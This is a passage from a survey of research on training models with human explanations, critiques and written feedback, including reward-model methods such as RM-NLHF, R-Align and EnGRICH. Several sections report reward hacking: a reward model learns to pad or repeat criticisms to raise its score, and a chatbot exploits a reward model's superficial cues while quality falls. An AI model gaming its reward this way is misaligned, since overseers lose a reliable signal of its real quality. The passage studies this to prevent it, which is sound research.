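Hancock and colleagues' method was about 2.5 to 50 times faster than labeling, the best result for explanations in any of these experiments. They report 5 to 100 times, but that compares the number of explanations with the number of labels, and each explanation took twice as long as a label. Ordinary training did better than the method once it had enough labels, because the rules mislabel some examples that annotators label correctly.

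Some of the advantage came from the unlabeled sentences, which the label-only classifier didn't use. When the researchers gave a classifier the same rules as extra input features instead, the average score fell from 46.6 to 37.1, compared with 30.2 for the classifier trained only on 60 labels. The explanations for the disease task are also unusual because someone translated them into English from an earlier project's coded rules, rather than writing them while labeling.

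An explanation can be right for one sentence and still make a bad rule. One annotator labeled a sentence "true" because the word "husband" came right before the first person's name. On other sentences, this rule was right only 13.6% of the time, while a rule that looked for "husband" right before the second person's name was right 66.2% of the time. In 57% of cases, Hancock and colleagues found a more accurate rule by making one small change. A perfect parser would have raised the average score by only 0.2 points. The explanations were rough hints that the voting and the classifier could then improve.

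### Why e-SNLI's explanations didn't raise accuracy

In e-SNLI, "Not all babies are blonde" explains why one sentence pair is neutral, but no parser could turn it into a useful rule for labeling the other pairs. Researchers therefore tried other ways to use the dataset.

*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) cites four studies that trained models to write free-text explanations as well as labels, none of which found an improvement in accuracy. Hase and Bansal call it surprising that a model can learn to write coherent explanations without getting better at the task. One possible reason is that the training rewards good labels and good explanations separately, so the model can learn to write explanations without using what it has learned when it chooses labels.

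Models do much better when they are given a human explanation of the item they have to label, but then a person has to judge and explain every new item. A developer can avoid this by training one model to write explanations and another to label items using them. When Wiegreffe and colleagues tried this with T5, a small language model, accuracy was 1.6 points lower on e-SNLI and 12 to 13 points lower on the two versions of CoS-E than it was for a model given no explanations. The labeling model had been trained on human explanations, which usually point to the right answer, but the machine-written ones often pointed to a wrong one. The losses were about half as large when the explaining model chose an answer along with its explanation.

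Hase and Bansal tried a third approach, in which the system searches the training data for explanations of similar items and adds them to each new item's input. It never retrieves an item's own explanation, so the label can't leak through it. They trained the search component and the classifier together. The table shows accuracy on e-SNLI with RoBERTa as the classifier.

| Training pairs | Labels only | With retrieved explanations |
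|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| 10,000 | 85.5% | 86.0% |
| 50,000 | 87.9% | 87.6% |
| 549,367 | 91.1% | 91.4% |

None of the differences between the two columns is statistically significant. The method also did not significantly improve results on two datasets about relations between people, places and things, although these had only about 200 explanations each. Explanations look worse when compared at equal cost. If a pair of short sentences with an explanation costs five times as much as one with only a label, 10,000 explained pairs cost as much as 50,000 labeled ones, which gave an accuracy 1.9 points higher.

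The same method worked very well on an artificial task. Each item was a list of numbers, and the label depended on whether one number appeared more often than another, for example whether there were more 80s than 40s. A code at the start of the list determined which numbers to compare, and the explanation gave the meaning of that code. There were 500 codes, with 10 training items for each. RoBERTa's accuracy was below 65% without explanations and above 98% with retrieved explanations. Training on ten times as many items without explanations raised accuracy only to 87%.

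The artificial explanations were useful partly because each one applied to other items with the same code, and the code made the explanation easy to find. (When Hase and Bansal removed the code from the lists, accuracy fell to about 55%.) They also helped because RoBERTa couldn't have learned the key beforehand. By contrast, the remark about blonde babies applies to few other sentence pairs, and RoBERTa has probably learned from its original training that babies differ in hair color. Hase and Bansal conclude that the real datasets don't meet at least one such condition, but their experiments don't show which.

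They also expected that as models learned more facts, people would have less to tell them, but the models would also get better at understanding what people told them.

### Explanations in prompts

The second trend was visible a year later in *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* (2022). Lampinen and colleagues put a few solved examples in a prompt, with or without human-written explanations of the answers, and tested language models of various sizes on 40 difficult tasks. The models received no further training, so any benefit from the explanations had to come from having them in the prompt.

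A longer prompt might help regardless of its content, so Lampinen and colleagues added controls. They shuffled the words of the explanations, attached each explanation to the wrong example, or replaced it with a true statement that explained nothing. The real explanations worked better than these controls, which suggests that the models used the connection between an example and its explanation. But only large models benefited.

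The benefit was much larger when the researchers revised the explanations to improve results on a small set of labeled questions. This tuning uses both explanations and labels. The effort of writing explanations matters less here than in the earlier experiments, because a prompt needs only a handful and a developer can write them carefully.

### Misleading cues and misleading reasons

In the landlord's emails, an explanation was supposed to show the model that leaks matter and plumbers don't. Hase and Bansal used their number lists to test whether explanations can do this. They trained the model on lists where the relevant comparison and an irrelevant one always gave the same answer, then tested it on lists where the two could differ. Accuracy was about 75%, which is what a model would get by answering yes whenever either comparison was true. This happened even when the explanation gave only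 the two relevant numbers.

Explanations solved the problem only when the two comparisons often disagreed in training and the explanation contained the full key. Accuracy then rose above 99%. RoBERTa apparently had to learn what the explanations meant from items on which the right and wrong interpretations led to different labels. That makes explanations least useful when two cues always occur together, which is when the landlord most needs them. But RoBERTa had not been trained on this number code, whereas a current language model has already learned what "because there is a leak" means. It might therefore learn the right cue from that explanation, at least if the annotator has identified it correctly.

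In some recent work, models test what they are told. Xu and colleagues' HELiX system prompts a language model for several theories of the task that fit the feedback so far. The model proposes the best action under each theory and scores every action under all of them. If one action is best under every theory, the system takes it. Otherwise, it tries the action with the highest score. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, HELiX earned more reward in the games Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model did by reasoning its way to a single action.

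*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) presents a similar system, TRACE, which tests the information it extracts from feedback before relying on it. On a movie recommendation task, TRACE succeeded 73% of the time within 20 attempts and 86% within 60, while the best prompting methods reached 42% and 48%. When the researchers corrupted the extracted information, TRACE held up better than a version that accumulated it without testing it, as long as TRACE could still reliably detect false information.

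Both systems get feedback from controlled environments on the problem they are working on, and they can check a doubtful claim by trying again. A model trained on a fixed set of human explanations can't do that. It may also gain less from the explanations if it already writes out its own reasoning, because it could work out many of the reasons itself. Explanations are most likely to help such a model when they contain something it can't infer, such as a company's unwritten policy or which of two cues the annotator cared about.

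To test whether explanations help, a developer could fine-tune one copy of a current model on explained labels and another on as many plain labels as the same money would buy. A third copy would get explanations swapped between items with the same label, like the mismatched explanations in Lampinen's prompts. If the third copy did as well as the first, the model would have learned only what an explanation usually sounds like. The test set for all three copies should include emails that thank the plumber.

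## Do human critiques make better reward models than preference labels?

A preference between two answers has only two possible values, so a model can often predict it without knowing the reason for it. This is especially a problem for generative reward models, which write a critique of both answers before giving a verdict. Developers usually train these models with an outcome reward, which is 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't, whatever the critique contains. In 2026 several teams began to reward the critique as well, mostly by comparing it with a human one.

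### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's critique with a human's on two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The first answer listed an economic crisis, social inequality and Enlightenment ideas, while the second mainly blamed Louis XVI's weakness. A generative reward model wrote that both were factually correct and chose the first for its structure. The human critique also favored the first, but because the second was inaccurate. An outcome reward gives the model full credit because it depends only on which answer the model chose.

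During training, the model judges each pair several times (eight in this study), and an algorithm called GRPO makes the judgments with above-average rewards more likely. GRPO reinforces everything in a successful judgment, including a bad critique that happened to come before the right verdict.

Some simple arithmetic shows how common such luck could be. Suppose a model finds the real reason for some of the pairs, always judges those correctly, and guesses on the rest. If its overall accuracy is *a*, then the share of its right verdicts that come from guessing is

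(1 − a) / a

At 80% accuracy, an estimated quarter of the correct verdicts are correct by chance. The table compares this estimate with Wang, Wang and colleagues' measurements on HelpSteer3-Preference, which has human critiques to compare against.

| Model | Accuracy | Right verdicts with a flawed critique | Estimate from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.1% | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.6% | 24% |
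| RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reward model | 65.0% | 44.2% | 54% |

The estimate is crude, but luck alone could cause problems of about this size. On mathematics problems, where guesses are almost never right, the researchers found very few correct answers with invalid reasoning.

"Flawed" here means that the critique's main arguments overlap too little with those in the human critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the overlap, including for its own critiques. Two people can prefer the same answer for different good reasons, as LiveNLI's annotators sometimes did, so a second person's critique would sometimes fail this test too. Wang, Wang and colleagues don't report how often that would happen, which makes it hard to know how much of the 26% is bad reasoning.

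### Paying for reasons that match

The RM-NLHF method adds a process reward for good critiques, so it needs an automatic way to recognize them. The researchers labeled 49 machine-written critiques as correct or incorrect and tested how well language models could reproduce those labels. When the models judged the critiques directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the researchers' labels on 36 of the 49, and the cheaper GPT-5 mini on 24. When the models instead compared each critique's core arguments with those of a human critique, Gemini matched 45 and GPT-5 mini matched 42.

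This is good evidence that human critiques contain information that isn't obvious from the labels and answers, at least to a weaker model. GPT-5 mini did no better than chance on its own, but it could use a human critique as a reference to check answers against. The sample is small, though, and newer models would probably need the critiques less.

The comparison produces an F1 score. Precision is the share of the model's core arguments that match a human one, recall is the share of the human arguments that the model found, and

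F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the annotator named a fatal error, such as a false central claim, only that error counts as a human argument. A model that names the error and one other core argument has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. With two other arguments, its F1 falls to 0.5. The reward for each judgment is then:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
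- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right and F1 is 0.5 or less
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and F1 is above 0.5

λ is a constant between 0 and 1 that sets how much a good critique is worth. The process reward depends on a right verdict because wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques, so a high F1 in such a case is probably a scoring error.

The reward model still learned to exploit the scoring. When the researchers scored critiques by recall alone, it learned to list as many criticisms as possible. With F1, it repeated the same criticism over and over after long training. The researchers then told the scoring model to check for repetition first and give repetitive critiques zero.

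### Extending the reward to pairs without critiques

Most preference datasets have no human critiques. In the main experiment, 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had them. Giving the bonus on those pairs and only the outcome reward on the rest did worse than using the outcome reward on every pair. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signals.

They therefore trained a second model, called MetaRM, to predict the reward from the question, the two answers and the machine-written critique. On pairs with human critiques, it learns to reproduce the reward that the comparison gave. On the other pairs, its prediction M replaces the comparison, and a right verdict earns

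1 + max(0, M − 1)

MetaRM has to be trained continually as the reward model changes, because otherwise it receives critiques unlike any in its training data and becomes less accurate. In a test with human critiques for only half of the pairs, the continually trained MetaRM worked about as well as using human critiques for all of them.

The most useful comparison removes only the process reward. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model's mean score on seven benchmarks is 0.616. The paper gives the full method's mean as 0.648, which would be a gain of 3.2 points, but the seven scores listed for it average 0.634, a gain of 1.9 points. All seven scores are higher with the process reward, by between 0.4 and 3.2 points.

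The correction also weakens the case for some of the design choices. The mean is 0.628 when wrong verdicts can earn the process reward and 0.633 when MetaRM is also trained on the pairs without critiques, practically the same as the full method.

Much of RM-NLHF's lead over earlier systems doesn't come from critiques. RM-R1, which started from the same base model and learned from verdicts alone, scored 0.576. RM-NLHF without its process reward scored 4 points higher, presumably because of its different data and training. Skywork-Reward, a conventional 8-billion-parameter reward model that gives only a score, reached 0.687, well above the 7-billion-parameter RM-NLHF. The two have different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using critiques instead of labels, but a developer choosing a small reward model might still prefer Skywork-Reward. The 32-billion-parameter RM-NLHF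 scored 0.730 and beat all the conventional models in the comparison, including one with 70 billion parameters.

The process reward seems to matter more when the reward model trains a chatbot. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained one chatbot with RM-NLHF and another with the version that learned only from verdicts, and four AI judges compared their answers. On average, the RM-NLHF chatbot won 52% of the time and lost 39%. It also wrote shorter answers, so AI judges' usual bias toward longer answers doesn't explain the result.

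### Accuracy can rise while the reasons get worse

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a more detailed approach to the same problem. GPT-5 split the human explanations for HelpSteer3 pairs into separate reasons and dropped vague ones. A model under test lists its five main reasons for a verdict, and another model matches them with the human ones. Each reason can match only once, so a single broad remark can't get credit for several specific ones. The result is a score called rationale consistency:

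rationale consistency = average of (total matching score / number of human reasons)

In one case, a user asked for ads of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips, telling people to play in advance to relieve stress. The annotators preferred answer B and had four points to make:

- Answer A never names the product.
- Answer A uses hashtags, which don't suit an ad.
- Answer A exceeds the character limit.
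- Answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. The larger model had found three of the four points, for a score of 75%, while o3-mini had found none. It praised B for its emojis, clearly labeled options and "Under 100 Characters" heading, without checking whether either answer kept to the limit.

The best of 19 models had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. Some models had similar accuracy but gave very different reasons, and o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's. Wang, Liu and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", which usually means that a model hides its real goals. Nothing in their results suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything, and a simpler explanation is that it relied on superficial cues.

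Training on verdicts alone also made the reasons worse. A base model's rationale consistency fell from 0.251 to 0.211 on HelpSteer3 pairs, and from 0.239 to 0.168 on a separate set of creative writing. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. If a simpler cue predicts the label about as well as careful checking does, the model gets no extra reward for checking carefully, so the training gradually removes that behavior.

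To prevent this, Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied the outcome reward by a score for the reasons:

reward = outcome (0 or 1) × average precision

Average precision is higher when a model lists its matching reasons first. Suppose there are four human reasons and the model's first and third reasons match. The precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the second and third matched instead, the score would be (1/2 + 2/3)/4, or 0.29.

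The comparison with verdict-only training used the same pairs, labels and procedure, so it isolates the effect of the reasons well. Scores are percentages of correct verdicts.

| Model and training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdicts only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdicts and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, verdicts only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, verdicts and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

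The large gains on JudgeBench are encouraging because its labels are based on checkable answers rather than taste. A model that had only learned to sound like the annotators shouldn't improve much there.

Rationale consistency itself rose to 0.372 on HelpSteer3 pairs, but this is less impressive because the training rewarded almost exactly what the test measures. On creative writing, which the training did not target, it rose only from 0.239 to 0.253, still much better than the 0.168 after verdict-only training.

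Rewarding only the reasons didn't work. The model then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, since nothing depended on the verdict any more.

### Whose reasons?

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a similar decline. The table shows their results for Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3.

| Training | Right verdict | Right verdicts with unsound reasons | Right verdict and sound reasons |
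|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Verdicts only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% |
| R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% |

Training on verdicts slightly raised accuracy but made the model's reasons less sound. The reasons don't always get worse, though. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the same training left accuracy on HelpSteer3 at 72.9% and slightly reduced the share of unsound reasons, from 45.8% to 44.6%.

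R-Align uses a stricter reward than RM-NLHF. The reward is 1 if the verdict is correct and a judge model determines that the critique captures the core of a reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. A correct verdict supported by a valid reason that is missing from the reference therefore gets the same reward as a wrong verdict. RM-NLHF would still give the correct verdict a reward of 1, which seems safer when annotators can reasonably disagree.

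Google's Gemini 3 Pro, not humans, wrote all of R-Align's reference explanations. For HelpSteer3 pairs, it merged several annotators' reviews into one explanation. For the other training data, which had only labels, it received the correct label and explained it. This second method is e-SNLI's procedure with a model writing the explanations, and it has the same weakness.

Gemini 3 Pro also graded the critiques in the benchmark, and its own critiques had the lowest rates of unsound reasoning of any model, from 1.6% to 5.6% on the three test sets. It probably does reason better than most of the others, but it was grading its critiques against explanations it had also written. So R-Align is good evidence that rewarding sound reasons helps, but only weak evidence that the reasons should come from people.

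Whether a reward model's reasons are sound seems to matter a lot for the chatbots it trains. Lai and colleagues trained two copies of the same chatbot, each with a different reward model. The reward models had almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, 74.1% and 74.7%. The first gave unsound reasons for 40% of its correct verdicts, and the chatbot trained with it kept improving. The second gave unsound reasons for 59%, and its chatbot got much worse even as its rewards rose, apparently because it had learned to exploit the superficial features the reward model favored.

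Across a handful of reward models, the share of HelpSteer3 judgments with both the right verdict and sound reasons correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the resulting chatbots, while accuracy alone correlated at 0.37. These figures could easily change, since there were so few models and several were closely related, but the difference is large.

### Turning critiques into checklists

RM-NLHF and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* both reduce a human critique to a single number for each judgment, which doesn't tell the reward model what it missed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of the content. They used 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques from HelpSteer3-Preference, and trained two helper models alongside the reward model:

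1. Qwen3.7-Max, a strong model from Alibaba, turns the human critiques into keypoints. A keypoint is a specific claim that a good critique should make, such as that answer A never names the product.
2. The first helper, a rubric generator, learns to write keypoints from the question and the two answers alone.
3. The second helper, a verifier, learns to mark whether a critique matches, misses or contradicts each keypoint. Qwen3.7-Max provides the marks it learns from.
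4. The reward model then trains on all 60,000 pairs. A right verdict earns 1 plus half of a score called Keypoint-F1, and a wrong verdict earns 0.
5. Meanwhile, the rubric generator keeps learning. On the 12,000 pairs, it earns more when its keypoints rank the reward model's critiques as the human-derived keypoints do. On the other 48,000, it earns more when critiques with right verdicts score higher than those with wrong ones.

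If a critique matches *m* keypoints, misses *u* and gets *e* wrong, precision is m/(m + e) and recall is m/(m + u + e). Combining them gives

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If the four points about the Tips ads are the keypoints, a critique might correctly note that answer A leaves out the name and exceeds the limit, not mention the hashtags, and wrongly claim that answer B tells people to play in advance. Then m = 2, u = 1 and e = 1, so Keypoint-F1 is 4/7, or 0.57, and the right verdict earns about 1.29. Dropping the false claim would raise Keypoint-F1 to 4/6, or 0.67, and correcting it would raise the score to 6/7, or 0.86.

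Getting a keypoint wrong lowers the score more than leaving it out, which discourages bluffing. But claims about anything not on the checklist are not penalized, even if they are false. In RM-NLHF, by contrast, every extra core argument lowers precision.

The keypoints also help when all eight of the reward model's verdicts on a pair are wrong. The verdicts then earn the same reward, so GRPO has no better judgment to reinforce. The system picks one of the eight critiques, shows the reward model which keypoints that critique missed or got wrong, and prompts it to judge the pair again without revealing the right answer. If the new verdict is right, it replaces the old one. Because there are only two options, some of these new verdicts will also be right by luck.

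### How large is the gain?

Li and colleagues compared their method with several others on the same two base models. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Pairs used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques and verdicts | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Outcome reward only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Outcome × average precision | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
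| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

EnGRICH beats the outcome reward by 3.3 points on Qwen3-4B and 2.9 on Gemma3-12B, with gains on every benchmark. The largest gains for Qwen3-4B were 6.4 points on an instruction-following test and 5.1 on a writing-quality test. The table gives one score per method and does not show how much scores would vary across repeated training runs.

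The two earlier critique methods perform about the same as training on labels alone. The comparison is unfair to the method of Wang, Liu and colleagues, which needs a human critique for every pair and so trained on a fifth of the data. Its training data also included none of the pairs from the mathematics, code and safety datasets that the label-only model used. Even so, 12,000 pairs with critiques gave about the same result as 60,000 with labels on Qwen3-4B, and a slightly worse one on Gemma3-12B. A label-only model trained on the same 12,000 pairs would show how much the critiques contributed.

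RM-NLHF gained 0.3 points on one model and lost 0.2 on the other. Unequal data can't explain this result, since it used all 60,000 pairs and the same human critiques as EnGRICH. In its creators' own test, RM-NLHF gained 1.9 points, but the base model there was much weaker and may have had more to learn from critiques. The method may also have worked less well in Li and colleagues' reimplementation, which used their own training setup and less data than the original.

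Training models to write the human critiques and verdicts was the least effective use of the critiques. It made Qwen3-4B worse than no training, but improved Gemma3-12B by about two points.

### How much of the gain comes from people?

Some of EnGRICH's gain could come from copying a stronger model. Its helper models learned from Qwen3.7-Max's keypoints and from Qwen3.7-Max's marks on a large number of critiques, while the outcome-only models were trained without either. Qwen3.7-Max is much stronger than the models in training, and it may have sharpened vague human remarks or added its own analysis of the answers.

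Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The averages below are calculated from the seven scores they report for each version.

| Version of EnGRICH | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.2 | 70.3 |
| No second attempts after eight wrong verdicts | 68.3 | 69.3 |
| No reward for keypoints | 66.9 | 68.2 |
| Only the outcome reward on the 48,000 pairs without critiques | 67.2 | 67.4 |
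| Rubric generator stops learning after the human critiques | 66.2 | 66.7 |

The last row is the most informative. When the rubric generator stopped training after learning from the human critiques, the reward model did about as well as it would have with the outcome reward alone. Almost all of the gain depended on further training, which used only labels for four fifths of the pairs. The critiques may have given the rubric generator a good start, but it needed the labels to learn to write useful checklists for other kinds of questions.

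Li and colleagues trained versions of their model with human critiques for 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 pairs, always with all 60,000 labels. They report that accuracy, critique quality and keypoint quality all improved as the number of human critiques grew, and that even a few thousand brought gains.

But the version with no critiques also had no keypoints or marks from Qwen3.7-Max, and both of its helper models started without any preparation. Adding the first 3,000 critiques therefore also added help from a stronger model on 3,000 pairs. A better control would have Qwen3.7-Max write keypoints for the same 12,000 pairs without seeing the human critiques. If that version scored as well as the full method, the annotators' reasons would have added little. The improvement from 3,000 to 12,000 critiques has the same problem, because the stronger model also helped on more pairs.

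If the gain does come from the critiques, it is cheap. By the earlier estimate, a brief justification makes a HelpSteer3-Preference comparison about 1.25 times as expensive, so 12,000 critiques cost as much as 3,000 more labels. All 60,000 labels raised Qwen3-4B's score by 3 points, so another 3,000 would hardly raise it by 3 more. This leaves out computing costs, which are higher for all the critique methods. For example, RM-NLHF's training steps took 17% to 26% longer than steps with the outcome reward alone.

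Rewarding keypoints also improved the critiques. When EnGRICH's verdict on HelpSteer3 was correct, its critique didn't match the human one in 28% of cases with Qwen3-4B and 17% with Gemma3-12B. Without the keypoint reward, the figures were 34% and 26%. GPT-5.5 graded the critiques, so these figures don't depend on EnGRICH's own verifier.

Training with EnGRICH also produced a better chatbot. Li and colleagues trained the same small chatbot with each of the Gemma reward models and tested each version on three benchmarks.

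| Reward model | Following exact instructions | General requests | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (chatbot before training) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Outcome reward only | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| RM-NLHF | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

The reward model trained only on labels made the chatbot slightly worse at following exact instructions, while EnGRICH's reward model made it better. A judge that doesn't count words, like o3-mini, can easily overrate a chatbot that writes well but breaks a word limit.

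### Choosing a reason from a list

A reward model can also use reasons without reading any text. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) teach a program to drive in a car-racing game. Their method, DROPJ, has four steps:

1. A model learns to simulate the game from recordings of earlier drives, so the program never has to crash in the real game to learn that crashing is bad.
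2. A person drives in the simulation for a few minutes, visiting both safe and unsafe situations.
3. The person compares pairs of short clips from those drives, says which is better, and indicates whether safety was the reason. A reward model learns from the answers.
4. The program plans its driving in the real game by simulating possible actions and choosing those with the highest predicted reward.

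The justification changes the reward model's target. An ordinary preference for the first clip gets a target probability of, say, 0.75. If the person preferred it because the second clip was unsafe, the target is 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a target of 0.75 corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, between the two clips. No finite gap reaches a target of 1, so training keeps pushing the rewards apart. The reward model therefore scores driving onto the grass much lower than taking a corner slowly, although the person expressed a simple preference in both cases.

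HelpSteer2-Preference did something similar by recording how strong each preference was. In DROPJ, the reason determines the strength, and a project can rank several reasons. It might use a target of 1 for hitting another car (an unlimited gap), 0.9 for a pothole (a gap of 2.2) and 0.8 for grass (a gap of 1.4).

In experiments with real users, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that safety justifications could make the driving significantly safer, or improve the aspect of safety a user cared about. They also warn that this can reduce performance or worsen other aspects of safety.

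These justifications are closer to a second label than to the critiques in HelpSteer3. The person clicks a reason instead of writing a paragraph, and no language model has to interpret it. But the person can only give reasons the designers thought of, and the designers also decide how much each one counts. Someone who disliked a clip because the car followed another too closely would have to call it unsafe or give no reason.

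## Can written feedback improve a model's answers directly?

A reward model passes a critique on to the chatbot only as a score, so if the chatbot leaves the product's name out of an ad for Tips, the score doesn't identify the omission. Other methods have a model rewrite the answer using the written feedback, then train the chatbot on the rewritten version.

### Training on revised summaries

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, call this imitation learning from language feedback. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, in four steps:

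1. An early OpenAI model, text-davinci-001, summarizes a post, and a person describes the summary's most important fault.
2. The model reads the post, the summary and the feedback, and writes five revisions.
3. The model answers five differently worded questions about whether each revision follows the feedback. The revision with the highest average probability of "yes" is the winner.
4. The developers fine-tune GPT-3 to produce the winning revision from the post alone.

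Only very large models could use feedback at the time. When asked to delete certain offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the next largest did so 8.2% of the time.

For each of 5,000 posts, one annotator wrote feedback on a summary, chose between two other summaries and wrote an ideal summary. Evaluators then compared each method's summaries of new posts with human-written ones.

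| Method | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on text-davinci-001's first summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions | 31.3% |
| The same, with a reward model choosing the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

Training on revisions worked slightly better than training on human summaries, even though the human summaries were themselves better. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that another model's revisions are easier for a model to imitate. But the 2.4-point difference is only about one standard error. The feedback also may not have been much less work to write than a summary, since an ideal summary had at most 48 tokens.

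The annotators' choices were more useful than their feedback. A reward model trained on the choices picked the best of 64 summaries from text-davinci-001 for each post, and the picked summaries beat those from every fine-tuned model. This method takes more compute at answering time because the model has to write 64 summaries per post. Using both the choices and the feedback gave the 50.8% in the last row, which comes from a separate evaluation.

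Scheurer and colleagues compared revisions that a model wrote with and without feedback. Evaluators preferred the revisions written without feedback to the original summary 59.4% of the time, and those written with feedback 63.9%. About two thirds of the improvement beyond an even split therefore came from asking for another draft. Feedback made more difference to the fault the annotator had named, which the model fixed 49.6% of the time with feedback and 30.8% without. The researchers didn't train a model on the revisions written without feedback, which would have shown how much the feedback contributed to the gains from training.

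An earlier version of the work, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), reported roughly human-level summaries from only 100 pieces of feedback. In the 2023 study, a model trained with 100 pieces did worse than text-davinci-001. Scheurer and colleagues point out that the researchers wrote the 2022 feedback themselves and often said what the new summary should include. The human summaries used in 2022 were also weaker. They came from Reddit, and evaluators preferred the annotators' new summaries to them 72% of the time.

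### A critic and an editor at answering time

For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues trained two models that improve an answer before the user sees it. A feedback model learned to imitate human annotators' feedback on 81,642 answers, and an edit model learned from people's edits of 14,461 answers. After a chatbot drafts an answer, the feedback model writes ten pieces of feedback on it. The system drops any that call the answer perfect, and the edit model revises the draft using up to three of the others.

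At first, the edit model returned about 30% of answers unchanged. Human edits leave most of an answer as it was, so a model trained to imitate them can do fairly well by copying the original. Reinforcement learning stopped the copying, using a reward model that gave higher scores to edits that followed the feedback.

The table shows what each part added to Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, an already strong chatbot. AlpacaEval has the easiest questions and Arena Hard the hardest.

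| Version | Human data used | AlpacaEval | MT Bench | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | None | 57.6 | 8.98 | 85.0 |
| Chatbot criticizes and edits its own answer | None | 64.6 | 9.11 | 84.6 |
| Feedback model, and the chatbot edits | Feedback | 66.2 | 8.94 | 85.4 |
| Edit model without feedback | Edits | 67.4 | 9.14 | 84.5 |
| Feedback model and edit model | Both | 64.4 | 9.12 | 86.4 |
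| The same, after reinforcement learning | Both | 62.8 | 9.16 | 87.0 |

In the second row, extra computation alone helps on easy questions but not on hard ones. The best test of the feedback is to compare the fourth and fifth rows, where the edit models learned from the same human edits. Feedback raised the Arena Hard score by 1.9 points and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 3. The Arena Hard margins of error are about 1.5 points, so the gain there is modest evidence that feedback helps with hard questions.

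The system improves further with more computation. Wang and colleagues generated eight drafts per question and gave each one 16 useful pieces of feedback, which they identified by counting words such as "however" and "lack". A reward model then chose the best edited answer. This raised the Arena Hard score to 91.0, compared with 88.5 when the same reward model chose the best of 16 unedited answers. Both methods generated a similar amount of text, so this is a fair comparison between feedback with editing and scores alone. With a newer model choosing the answer, the score reached 92.7, slightly above DeepSeek R1's 92.3 in March 2025, but Wang and colleagues don't report a best-of-16 score using that newer model.

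People also compared answers to 50 prompts. They judged the full system's answer better on 16 prompts and worse on seven, with 21 ties and six prompts excluded. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

Editors sometimes ignored the feedback, so Wang and colleagues removed unused feedback from the training data to make the model apply every piece it gets. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained this way may follow feedback even when it is wrong. Wang and colleagues didn't test the edit model on deliberately false feedback, so their results don't show how often such feedback would make it spoil a good answer.

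### When a remark applies too widely

Feedback can also be right about one answer and wrong about the next. A user who writes "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" presumably doesn't mind them in messages to friends. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, call it overgeneralization when a model applies such a remark where it isn't relevant. Their method, C3PO, has four steps:

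1. GPT-4 writes requests to which the remark applies, and similar ones to which it doesn't. If the remark is that Python coding questions should get only code, a request for a queue in Python is relevant. A question about whether Python or Julia is more popular is a near miss.
2. The developers add unrelated requests from an existing collection.
3. The model being trained answers all the requests. Where the remark applies, it also revises its answer to follow the remark.
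4. Training teaches the model to prefer the revised answers where the remark applies and to keep giving its original answers elsewhere.

The training loss has a term for each kind of request:

loss = preference loss (relevant) + λ₁ × imitation loss (unrelated) + λ₂ × imitation loss (near misses)

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training protects the old behavior. Stephan and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B with 100 remarks, half written by them and half by GPT-4. In the table, a score of 1 in the first column means the model follows the remark much better than before wherever it applies. The second column measures how much the answers change where the remark doesn't apply, so lower is better.

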